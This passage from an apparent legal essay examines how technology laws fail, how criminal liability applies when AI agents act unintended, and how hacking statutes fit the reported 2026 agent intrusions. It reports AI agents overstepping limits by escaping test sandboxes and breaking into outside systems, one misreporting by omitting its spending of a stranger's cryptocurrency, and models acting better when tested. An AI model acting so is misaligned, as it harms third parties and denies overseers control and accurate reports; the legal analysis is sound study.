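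Legislatures also fixed laws that were too narrow much more readily than laws that were too broad. They amended or replaced ten of the thirteen narrow laws, but mostly left courts and prosecutors to limit the five broad ones. When a law is too narrow, someone who caused harm tends to go free and the press reports it, whereas a law that is too broad mainly threatens people who haven't yet been charged. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, an American law review article, add that lawmakers may find it harder to revise an existing law, and reopen the compromises behind it, than to write a new one.

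### Four kinds of problem

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) distinguishes four legal problems that a new technology can create. People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies, as when German judges had to decide whether electricity was a thing. A rule may clearly cover cases it shouldn't, as when a pen register law covers advertising software. Or the reason for a rule may have disappeared, as with the rule that treats a six-month-old email as abandoned.

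Bennett Moses argues that lawmakers are to blame for a rule that was badly aimed from the start, but if technology has changed since the rule was made, they may be at fault only for reacting slowly. By that standard, most of the short-lived laws in the table had ordinary drafting faults, which more care could have prevented.

But no drafter can provide for everything. For most of history nobody needed to define the word "mother". It became ambiguous when in vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth.

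### Does neutral wording last?

The standard advice to drafters is to write technology-neutral law, which names a harm or a kind of conduct rather than a device. *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) examines technology neutrality as a policy slogan with several potential meanings, and *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that supporters use the term in different senses.

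Reed's analysis, as Crootof and Ard summarise it, distinguishes rules that apply whatever technology a person uses from rules that concern one technology but apply however it is implemented. The Fraud Act is of the first type, because it covers lies told by letter as well as those told through a website. The CMA is of the second type, because it applies only to computers but covers every kind of computer. Reed also discussed how a rule can look neutral and still favour one technology indirectly.

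Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show why technological neutrality has a limit. A rule requiring anti-lock brakes excludes any other system that works as well. A rule setting a maximum stopping distance is neutral among existing brakes, but it would exclude an imaginary car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Each more abstract version covers more inventions, until the rule requires only that everyone act to preserve human life. That rule would be neutral but would give a car maker almost no guidance. A criminal law has to be much more specific, because it must give people fair warning of what it prohibits.

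The Fraud Act and the Protection from Harassment Act are good evidence for neutral wording, since neither has needed an amendment to cover a new device. California's pen register law fits this pattern worst, because its neutral phrase "device or process" let plaintiffs use a police surveillance law against ordinary websites. Germany's computer fraud offence, which explicitly covers data processing, lasted almost five times as long as California's law.

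One explanation, from Birnhack's *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, is that a law can assume a particular kind of technology without naming it. The CFAA's rule on authorization does not mention passwords, but it makes most sense for a computer that has them.

In a 2010 article against technology-neutral surveillance laws, the American law professor Paul Ohm argued that laws written for a specific technology have an overlooked advantage, because they expire by themselves. A law about telephones does not govern the internet, so legislators have to decide again when people move to the new technology, and by then they know more about it. The argument is attractive for surveillance, where a neutral law can give the police each new tool without a debate.

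But the debate does not always follow. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying. The Act did not cover computer hard drives, and Crootof and Ard say that MP3 players left it without practical effect in less than six years. Bennett Moses notes that when a vast amount of copying moved to the internet, the Act provided no compensation for it.

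Specific laws don't always expire, either. The 180-day rule, the hardest case for Ohm's argument, was specific to the storage habits of 1986. People kept using email after those habits changed, so the rule continued to apply to it. Crootof and Ard also found that New York law still required public passenger lifts to have a seat for the operator when they wrote.

American copyright law has the opposite problem. It restricts copying by any method "now known or later developed", so new copying methods don't make it obsolete. Congress designed it in 1976 for established industries and large-scale bootleggers, but personal computers later brought ordinary consumers within it, and even reading an e-book can involve making a copy. Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* questioned technology-neutral drafting. Linford's reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*,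 proposed improving neutrality by requiring copyright owners to license their work. The law's extension to consumers gives doubts like Greenberg's some support, because the same wording came to govern people it wasn't designed for.

### The interest a law protects

Whether a law lasts may depend more on the interest it protects than on its wording. Criminal damage was a better charge against Whiteley than forgery was against the Prestel intruders, because it protected what Whiteley's victims had lost. Laws against a definite harm, such as financial loss or bodily injury, have generally kept working when people found new ways to cause it.

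The hacking statutes never made clear whether they protect machines, information or the owner's wishes, so judges had no clear purpose to guide them when someone broke a website's terms. The later versions of the federal stalking law aim to prevent distress, but that purpose is too broad because satire and journalism also cause distress.

However, a law that protects a well-chosen interest can still fail because of bad wording. The Massachusetts upskirting case involved just the kind of privacy that a "Peeping Tom" law exists to protect, but the judges could not apply the law. A court can use the protected interest to choose between two possible readings, but a criminal court cannot use it to add a reading that the words exclude.

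### Fault and undefined terms

A demanding mental element should stop a broad law from catching harmless conduct, and fraud law is the best evidence that it can. The Fraud Act relies heavily on its requirement of dishonesty, whereas the hacking statutes require much less. Under the Computer Misuse Act (CMA), someone who knows that their access is unauthorised is guilty even if they only wanted to check whether a charity's website was genuine.

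The 2015 offence of sharing private sexual images failed largely because it required demanding proof of intent. It did not cover men who shared pictures to impress their friends, much as American criminal copyright law did not cover LaMacchia.

Whether a law lasted seems to depend on whether it required proof of fault or of a particular motive. Dishonesty is part of what makes fraud wrong, and sharing an intimate picture is wrong partly because the person sharing it has no reasonable belief in consent. A particular motive usually isn't part of the wrong, and people do harm for more reasons than a drafter will think to list.

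Leaving the central term undefined worked for "computer" in the CMA but not for "without authorization" in the CFAA. People broadly agree on what a computer is, so few defendants dispute it, but they disagree in good faith about what counts as authorization, and that question decides most of the difficult cases.

"Harassment" does not fit this explanation well. Nearly everything in the 1997 Act depends on the term, which is left almost undefined, yet the Act has worked tolerably. The requirement of at least two incidents and the defence of reasonable conduct probably limit the offence in some of the ways a definition would have.

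### Who enforces the law, and who reviews it

The same wording covers more conduct when private plaintiffs can collect a fixed sum for each violation, as happened under California's 1967 eavesdropping law. Victims of harassment in England can also sue, but no statute entitles them to a fixed sum for each unwanted message, and the harassment law has not expanded in the same way. Private lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation, though, because only prosecutors bring mail fraud charges, and they stretched that statute further than almost any other law in the table.

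Bennett Moses relies more on institutions than on wording to keep the law up to date. She argues that neutrality should be a property of the whole legal system, with agencies, courts and law reform bodies updating individual rules. American copyright law does this on a small scale. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but officials consider requests for exceptions every three years. They had exempted fourteen classes of works by 2021, although Crootof and Ard report that many scholars think the process serves the public poorly.

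The law on intimate images is the strongest example against relying on review. Parliament enacted the Law Commission's 2022 scheme only piecemeal, over several years. A body that can only make recommendations depends on a legislature with the time and will to follow them.

### Does technology need law of its own?

Judge Frank Easterbrook gave the best-known argument against special treatment at a 1996 conference on internet law, and Ard and Crootof's coursebook *Technology Law* (2025) reprints the central passage. Easterbrook compared the subject to a "law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about people who bought horses or got kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn less than one who studied property, contracts and torts. Easterbrook also thought it futile to tailor the law to lawyers' beliefs about computers, because those beliefs were likely to be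 wrong and would soon be out of date.

Lawrence Lessig, another American law professor, replied in 1999 that lawyers could learn from the internet because it showed how far design controls behaviour. No law needs to forbid stealing skyscrapers, since nobody can carry one away. Software also limits what people can do, and its designers can change those limits, as Google did when it moved Location History off its own servers.

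Fraud law supports Easterbrook's argument, because a general rule against cheating covered fraud by telephone and then by email. The Prestel case fits his argument worst, because English law had plenty of general rules and none of them covered that intrusion. Lessig's argument helps to explain why the forgery charge was so fragile, since the charge depended on a detail of the system that a programmer could have changed. It does not show that a legislature should have written a new offence, because a better password system might have worked as well.

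Crootof and Ard take a middle position. They think it unhelpful to ask whether a technology is exceptional, and propose three steps:

1. Identify the uncertainty. It may concern whether a law applies, whether the law still serves its purpose, or who should decide. A speed limit may well apply to a self-driving car as written. If its purpose is to allow for slow human reactions, the car may not need it, but a limit meant to save fuel still makes sense. A court, a legislature and a road safety agency would each lack something they need to settle the matter.
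2. Choose how cautious to be. A permissive approach allows the technology until someone proves harm, so the people it hurts have to campaign for change. A precautionary approach puts that burden on the people who profit from it.
3. Choose a response, which can be to stretch the old law, write a new one or rethink the whole system of regulation.

The second step helps explain differences that the wording of statutes cannot. Businesses facing lawsuits under California's pen register law had money and an organised lobby, and they won relief about three years after the first ruling against them. British security researchers have been asking for a defence since 2020 and still do not have one.

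The framework also includes a warning against careless analogies. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines. This required submarines to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, but a small submarine has no room for them. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, but it still technically binds the states that accepted it.

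### How far to trust the comparison

Nineteen laws are too few for statistics, and they are not independent of each other. For example, both hacking statutes rest on permission, so counting their problems separately partly counts the same problem twice. The dates also depend on which failure we judge, in hindsight, to be the first serious one. The table gives the CMA access offence fifteen years because a court convicted Daniel Cuthbert in 2005. Someone who thought the 1997 *Bignell* ruling was the first serious failure would give it seven years and call it too narrow.

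Famous failures are also over-represented in the table. Crootof and Ard observe that headline-grabbing cases make it easy to overlook how often existing law works without attracting attention. In *Technology Law* they give the example of the latest Honda Civic, which everyone assumes is subject to the old speed limits. A list that relies on landmark judgments contains hardly any such cases. The table omits theft of mobile phones for the same reason, although the very old offence of theft covers it successfully.

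Other laws look durable because hardly anyone enforces them. Prosecutors have used the CMA sparingly, so courts have had few chances to find fault with it. The access offence held up for fifteen years partly because it took that long for a sympathetic defendant to appear.

### Tests for a new bill

No single explanation fits every case in the table, but each suggests a test that legislators can apply before they vote. The second test below deserves the most time because it could have exposed most of the early failures.

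1. State the harm in one sentence without naming a device. Does the bill prohibit causing that harm, or only the usual way of causing it today?
2. List five ways in which people already cause the harm, and five harmless things that people do with the same technology. Does the bill cover every harmful example and no harmless one?
3. If guilt depends on permission, who gives it, and can they attach conditions that nobody reads?
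4. Does the mental element describe what makes the conduct wrong, or does it demand a motive that many offenders will not have?
5. Which word will most trials be about? If the bill leaves it undefined, would two honest people agree on what it means?
6. Suppose an ordinary business breaks the rule once for each of its customers. Would the total penalty be absurd, and could anyone collect it without proving a loss?
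7. Who must report on how the law is working, and by what date? Can the legislature act on that report to narrow the law as easily as to extend it?

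## Who is guilty when no person intended what an AI system did?

Telephones, hidden cameras and stolen passwords changed how people committed crimes, but prosecutors could still look for a person who meant to commit them. With an AI agent, which plans and acts through software with little step-by-step direction, there may be no such person. Someone can ask the agent for something lawful and it can use unlawful means, without anyone having the intention or knowledge that the offence requires.

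Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to sell its refurbished laptops for as much as it can get. A buyer asks about the battery, and the agent replies that the shop fitted a new one last month. The shop's records, which the agent can read, show that this is false. The buyer pays £600. A salesman who sent that message knowing it was false would have committed fraud, but software cannot be a defendant. Whether anyone is guilty depends on what the people around the agent wanted and knew.

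### People who wanted the crime

If the shop's owner told the agent to lie, the agent is only a tool, and the owner is guilty. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019), an American law review article, gives the example of a hacker who uses AI to steal from bank accounts, which existing offences already cover. This holds however much of the work the software does. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*. It would be easy to prove the hackers' intent, although they would be hard to arrest.

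The *innocent-agent doctrine* covers people who commit a crime through someone who is not guilty of it. In the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed part of it to their child, who died. He was guilty of murder, but she was not. Similarly, an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty of the delivery.

The doctrine adds little in cases involving AI agents, though it seems to fit them. Abbott and Sarch explain that it applies only if the person using the innocent agent intends it to bring about the prohibited result, or at least knows that it will. A shop owner with that intent or knowledge would be guilty even without the doctrine, because the AI agent would be treated as a tool. If the owner neither wanted nor expected the agent to lie, the doctrine does not apply.

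This question matters more when AI agents hire people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes RentAHuman, a website where agents can pay people to do physical tasks. One agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Krook imagines an agent dividing a terrorist plot into such tasks, so that one worker buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack and a third buys tickets to a sporting event. Each does something lawful without knowing the plan, so none is guilty. If a human devised the plot, the law can hold that person responsible as if they had done everything themselves. If the agent devised it unasked, there may be nobody the law can hold responsible in this way.

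### Helpers and encouragers

A person who intentionally helps or encourages someone else's crime can be guilty as an accessory. Normally, somebody must have committed that crime, and an AI agent cannot commit one. The laptop shop also lacked the required intent, because it meant only to sell laptops.

Krook, citing a 1985 ruling, argues that when a user sends an agent to commit one crime and it commits a worse one, the user is guilty of the second crime if it is of the same kind and the user foresaw it as possible. But the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and now treats foresight only as evidence of intention. If someone helps with a theft and their partner foreseeably goes on to commit a murder, some American courts can convict the helper of the murder too, but even this stricter rule requires a first crime.

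Accessory law also has a gap when software encourages a human to commit a crime. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Krook compares this to a 1997 English ruling, under which saying "oh goody" to someone who announces a murder can be enough encouragement. Prosecutors could have charged a friend who sent Chail the same messages intending to encourage him.

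### People who knew about the risk

Recklessness is a more promising basis for a charge, because the prosecution does not have to prove that anyone wanted the harm. Abbott and Sarch argue that developers or users who foresee a substantial and unjustified risk that an AI will kill someone could be guilty of reckless homicide. If they did not foresee the risk but should have, they may face a lesser charge based on negligence.

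Krook mentions an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training although nobody had asked it to, and another agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. After incidents like these and the 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, few operators can still credibly say they did not know that agents break rules.

But an operator may know that agents sometimes misbehave without knowing that this agent might lie about batteries, so a court would have to decide how specific the knowledge must be. It would also have to decide whether running the agent was unjustified, which should depend partly on how easily the operator could have checked it. Recklessness is also not enough for the many offences that require intention or knowledge.

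The Law Commission raised a similar problem in its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*, with the example of a company whose AI system sends investors false statements. If nobody checks the messages, employees do "not therefore know that the false statements were being made" (quoted in PPC Land, *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). The company would then be safer from prosecution if it did not check the messages.

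Courts partly answer this with *wilful blindness*, which they treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A shop owner who gets complaints about the agent's lies and then deletes its transcripts unread probably meets both conditions, but an owner who never thought of keeping transcripts does not.

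### The worm that spread too fast

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) is the nearest precedent for software that does more harm than its author wanted. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to expose weak security on the internet. In November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another.

Morris did not want the worm to crash anything. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally left the computer alone if it did. But programmers could have blocked the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one in every seven times a computer reported having one. He underestimated how often the worm would check. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and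 more than $53,000.

The CFAA then punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more by damaging information or preventing authorised use. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The appeals court disagreed, because the 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm, but in 1986 Congress put "intentionally" before the access only. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. Kerr cites a 1996 case in which another defendant lost with the same argument.

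Under this approach, a person who sends an agent to break into one company could also be liable for damage they never intended. But Morris did intend the unauthorised access. If a user asks for a market report and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to write it, the user intended neither the access nor the damage, so *Morris* does not help the prosecution.

Abbott and Sarch would extend the same idea beyond hacking. In their example, hackers use an AI to drain currency from a fund, and the AI unforeseeably shuts down an electrical grid. They suggest an offence of "Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI", modelled on the American felony murder rule, under which a burglar can be guilty of murder if a startled householder dies of a heart attack. This seems fair to the hackers, who had already chosen to commit a crime, but the offence would not apply to the laptop shop.

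### The nearest human

When a machine causes a death, prosecutors may find it easiest to charge the person closest to the machine. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify what she was. Uber had turned off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. The authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show and looking down, while her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program (Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023)).

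Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, decided in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona requires recklessness, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

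Federal investigators thought Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of drivers. Her lawyer argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) cite the case in *Operational Agency* as an example of how blame can fall on the nearest human, whether or not that person controlled the system. This is a little unfair to the prosecutors, because Vasquez could have braked and it was her job to. But other people at Uber had decided that one person watching an automated car was enough protection, and no criminal court examined that decision.

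An AI agent that works overnight on a server may have no human monitor like Vasquez. If a company does assign an employee to watch it, that employee becomes the easiest person to prosecute.

### When the operator is a company

The rules of attribution, which determine whose acts and state of mind count as a company's, are broadest in the United States. Under federal law, a company is criminally liable if an employee or agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee is junior or disobeying instructions.

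However, this still requires a human who committed a crime. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not "agents" in the common-law sense, so a company does not acquire an intention from its software. Some American courts have attributed the combined knowledge of several employees to their company, even when no single employee knew all of it. But this approach does not work if no employee knew anything about the lie.

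English law traditionally based a company's guilt on that of its "directing mind and will", usually a director. For fraud and other economic crimes, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 extended this to senior managers acting within their authority. The Act also made it an offence for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud meant to benefit it, unless it had reasonable prevention procedures.

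The failure-to-prevent offence is the closest existing model for AI agents, because it punishes poor supervision without proof that any director knew about the fraud. But an associated person, such as an employee or a contractor, must commit the fraud. A large retailer whose salesman lies about batteries to benefit the company is liable unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures, but it is not liable under this offence if its AI agent tells the same lie and no human is guilty.

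### Krook's twenty combinations

Krook worked through five scenarios and asked whether each of four actors would be criminally liable under existing law. The answer is always no for the AI itself, and the table shows the results for the other three actors.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks the law in pursuit of a lawful goal | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
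| User gets round the safeguards to commit a crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook finds that one of the twenty combinations creates clear liability, ten depend on proof of a mental state such as knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine create no liability. Krook concludes that the law needs reform.

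The conclusion may be right, but the count exaggerates the problem. In five of the nine failures, the actor who escapes liability is the AI itself. In another it is an unidentified user, and the difficulty is finding the culprit, as it was for police investigating fake images made with Grok. The remaining three appear to be the user and the developer in the first scenario and the developer in the last. It is also not necessarily a failure when one actor escapes liability. If a user plans a bank robbery and an unsuspecting worker rents the van, the law should convict only the user.

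Krook also seems too quick to rule out liability in the first scenario, where a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme. Krook reasons that the user did not intend a crime. But a user who gave an agent that instruction and access to money, then left it unsupervised for weeks, might well be reckless, or at least negligent. Liability would depend on the offence and on what the user knew about the agent.

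### Who is guilty of the lie about the battery?

The laptop sale is in the first scenario. The Fraud Act requires dishonesty, but a seller need not be certain that a statement is untrue or misleading. It is enough to know that it *might be*. Assuming a court would treat the agent's statement as one that the owner made, which no English appeal court appears to have decided, the likely results are these:

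| What the shop's owner did | Is the owner guilty of fraud? |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to say whatever would close the sale, true or not | Yes |
| Read transcripts of earlier lies and left the agent running | Probably, because the owner knew its statements might be untrue |
| Suspected lies and deleted the transcripts unread | Possibly, if prosecutors can prove the suspicion |
| Never considered whether the agent might lie | No |
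| Told the agent to be honest and regularly checked its messages | No |

American wire fraud law would probably give similar results. It requires intent to defraud, though some courts accept reckless indifference to the truth.

The last two rows are awkward because the careful owner and the thoughtless owner get the same result. Neither was dishonest, and stretching the Fraud Act to cover the thoughtless owner would remove the requirement of dishonesty, which is the Act's main safeguard.

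Other laws can distinguish a careful owner from a thoughtless one. Under British consumer law, it is an offence for a trader to mislead a consumer in ways that affect their decision to buy, without proof that the trader knew, but traders who took all reasonable precautions have a defence. The buyer also has civil claims against the shop. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

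Whether the developer is guilty depends on what it knew and what it told the shop. If its tests showed that the agent often lied to close sales, and it advertised the agent as honest, the developer may have defrauded the shop. Fraud against the laptop buyer would be harder to show, because the developer had no dealings with the buyer.

### Should the AI itself be the offender?

Some scholars would make the AI itself a defendant when no person intended what it did. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed this direct liability as one of three models and compared AI systems with corporations, which the law already convicts although they have no bodies or minds of their own.

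Abbott and Sarch considered this idea seriously but rejected it. They focus on what they call "Hard AI Crime", in which an AI does something that would be criminal for a human and no identifiable person is to blame. Their inspiration was Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on random purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. In their harder hypothetical, a program that buys class materials for Harvard students learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die. If the programmers took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this, neither innocent agency nor negligence applies. The programmers also committed no underlying crime on which a court could base liability for the deaths.

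Abbott and Sarch argue that convicting an AI could deter developers and owners, who would not want to lose a valuable system, and would formally condemn the harm. But courts would need a way to decide what an AI intended, and legislatures would have to give it some form of legal personality. Abbott and Sarch worry that rights might follow, as they did for corporations. They conclude that the benefits do not justify these changes when other measures can achieve much the same.

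They prefer a "Responsible Person" for each AI, by default the manufacturer or supplier of a commercial product. That person would have a legal duty to supervise the AI and could be punished for negligently or recklessly failing to do so. This punishes people for their own conduct rather than the machine's. They reject a broader offence of building a system that might foreseeably cause some serious harm, because most early developers of the internet would have been guilty of it. They were also cautious because there had been no high-profile Hard AI Crimes by 2019. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that argument.

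Krook adds practical objections to punishing an AI. If a court bans one copy of an agent, the user can open a new chat. If it bans the whole model, it also stops every copy that caused no harm. Prison has no effect on software, which can also copy itself elsewhere. These objections are strong against punishing an AI for its own sake, but weaker if the aim is to make its owner more careful, since losing a model would be expensive.

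### Duties without rights

A newer proposal would put legal duties on AI agents without necessarily punishing them. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit their users. But the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one. For this reason, O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it.

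O'Keefe considers two solutions. The *fictive* approach treats "the agent broke the law" as shorthand for "the agent did something that would be illegal for a human". The *actual* approach, which O'Keefe prefers in at least some cases, imposes real legal duties on the agent but need not give it any rights.

The fictive approach is easier because it requires no new legal category. It works well for the laptop lie, which a human could have told, but less well for things no human can do, such as delegating a task to a thousand copies of oneself or erasing one's own memory. It also cannot apply to a rule written only for AI agents, because a human could not break that rule. An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee broke a duty. If agents had duties of their own, courts could hold operators liable in the same way.

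*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) considers the legal half of the proposal workable. Spanish law already lets authorities fine "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds. An AI agent could similarly have its own pool of money to pay fines and damages, and need official approval before anyone deployed it.

She worries that the system would reward agents that only appear to comply with the law. Experiments have shown models recognising that they are being tested and behaving better for that reason, so a developer could train an agent that obeys the law in tests and breaks it later. She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its purpose. Following the letter may lead it to look for loopholes, but following the purpose requires the moral judgements that the proposal was partly meant to avoid.

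The Law Commission has not taken a side. In a 2025 paper, it warned of "liability gaps" in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does, and called legal personality for AI a "potentially radical option" (Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025)). It noted that if AI were given legal personality, the law would need a way to sanction an AI that committed an offence (Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*).

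Mukherjee and Chang would give AI systems no legal status and use their behaviour as evidence about people. A court would examine what goal the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then trace each to the human who chose it. Safeguards look like the most useful of the three, since a developer who removed one after a warning was probably reckless. The system's goal is weaker evidence. The laptop agent may have pursued a sale through a lie, but this does not show that its owner wanted the lie.

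Actual duties could make it easier for the buyer to sue the shop, but they would not settle that criminal case either. Fraud would still require dishonesty, and a court would have to decide what dishonesty means for software. O'Keefe accepts that courts may need new rules for applying mental elements to AI agents.

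## What did the AI agent intrusions of 2026 show about hacking law?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into organisations' computers without any person telling them to. The United States and Britain already had hacking statutes, so prosecutors did not have to look for an older offence to stretch, as they had after the Prestel break-in. But those statutes punish a person who deliberately enters someone else's computer, and it is hard to identify such a person in these cases.

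### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these began looking for answers elsewhere.

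One place they looked was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They used other people's exposed login details, ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, puts the total at roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, and the company publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

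The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Many already had the right answer but kept going because they had read that they would also be marked on how they found it. OpenAI's version of the marking did not check this. The agents' written reasoning shows some awareness of the legal problem. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated over harming a real company's systems, and a different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

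Other incidents soon came to light. The day before admitting its role, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) includes Meta and Google among the companies whose models carried out such hacks.

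In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed some data from US government websites (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026)). Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports a breach of an Australian government health website.

Some of these intrusions began during ordinary work rather than hacking tests. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes models that were asked to look up public data but broke into the live systems and took non-public records. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report.

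### The American statute, clause by clause

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's agents would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". He is right, and this shows that there is little doubt about the conduct. But that change also adds the one thing prosecutors lack, a person who meant to do it. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve OpenAI's test results, the employee would be guilty and OpenAI probably would be too.

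The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) contains several offences that might apply.

| Clause of section 1030 | What prosecutors must prove | Difficulty if nobody directed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorization, and obtaining information | No person meant to enter the victim's computer |
| (a)(3) | Intentional access without authorization to a non-public US government computer | The same, and a public website may not qualify |
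| (a)(4) | Knowing access without authorization, with intent to defraud, and obtaining something of value | No person meant to cheat anyone |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending code or a command, and intentionally causing damage | No person meant to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization, and recklessly causing damage | Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access |
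| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorization, and causing damage and loss | No fault is needed for the damage, but the access must still be intentional |

Most of the argument has been about clause (a)(5)(B), because it mentions recklessness. Cohen and colleagues think there is a "plausible" case against a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and runs it in an environment connected to outside networks, because the company disregarded a known risk. Their two main precedents are *Morris*, about the worm that spread too fast, and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a car maker sent a software update that had unintended effects on a customer's car. The court held that the customer had alleged enough intent for the claim to proceed.

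In both cases, however, someone deliberately entered a computer, and only the harm was accidental. Morris released his worm to get into other people's machines, and Porsche meant to update the car. OpenAI told its agents to attack software that it had set up for the test. That instruction does not show an intent to enter anyone else's computers, even if OpenAI should have supervised the agents more closely.

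Under clause (a)(5)(C), prosecutors who could prove intentional access to Hugging Face would not need to show recklessness. But recklessness about the damage, however great, cannot replace proof of intentional access.

They would also have to prove damage, which the statute defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying private files does not obviously do that, although taking control of a server may.

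Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. The department's guidance supports him, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known that its agents were inside Hugging Face until the intrusion was over.

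Bailey's view is more convincing on the statute's current text. The Ballard Spahr lawyers are right that OpenAI's precautions could be called reckless, but Congress did not make it a crime to recklessly allow a computer intrusion.

Hugging Face could sue under the CFAA without proving its case beyond reasonable doubt. But a civil claim requires a violation of the same clauses as a criminal case, so Hugging Face would still have to show intentional access. Congress also barred CFAA lawsuits over negligently designed software. An AI company would probably argue that a model that breaks rules is badly designed software, and that the bar therefore protects the company.

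### Does repetition turn an accident into knowledge?

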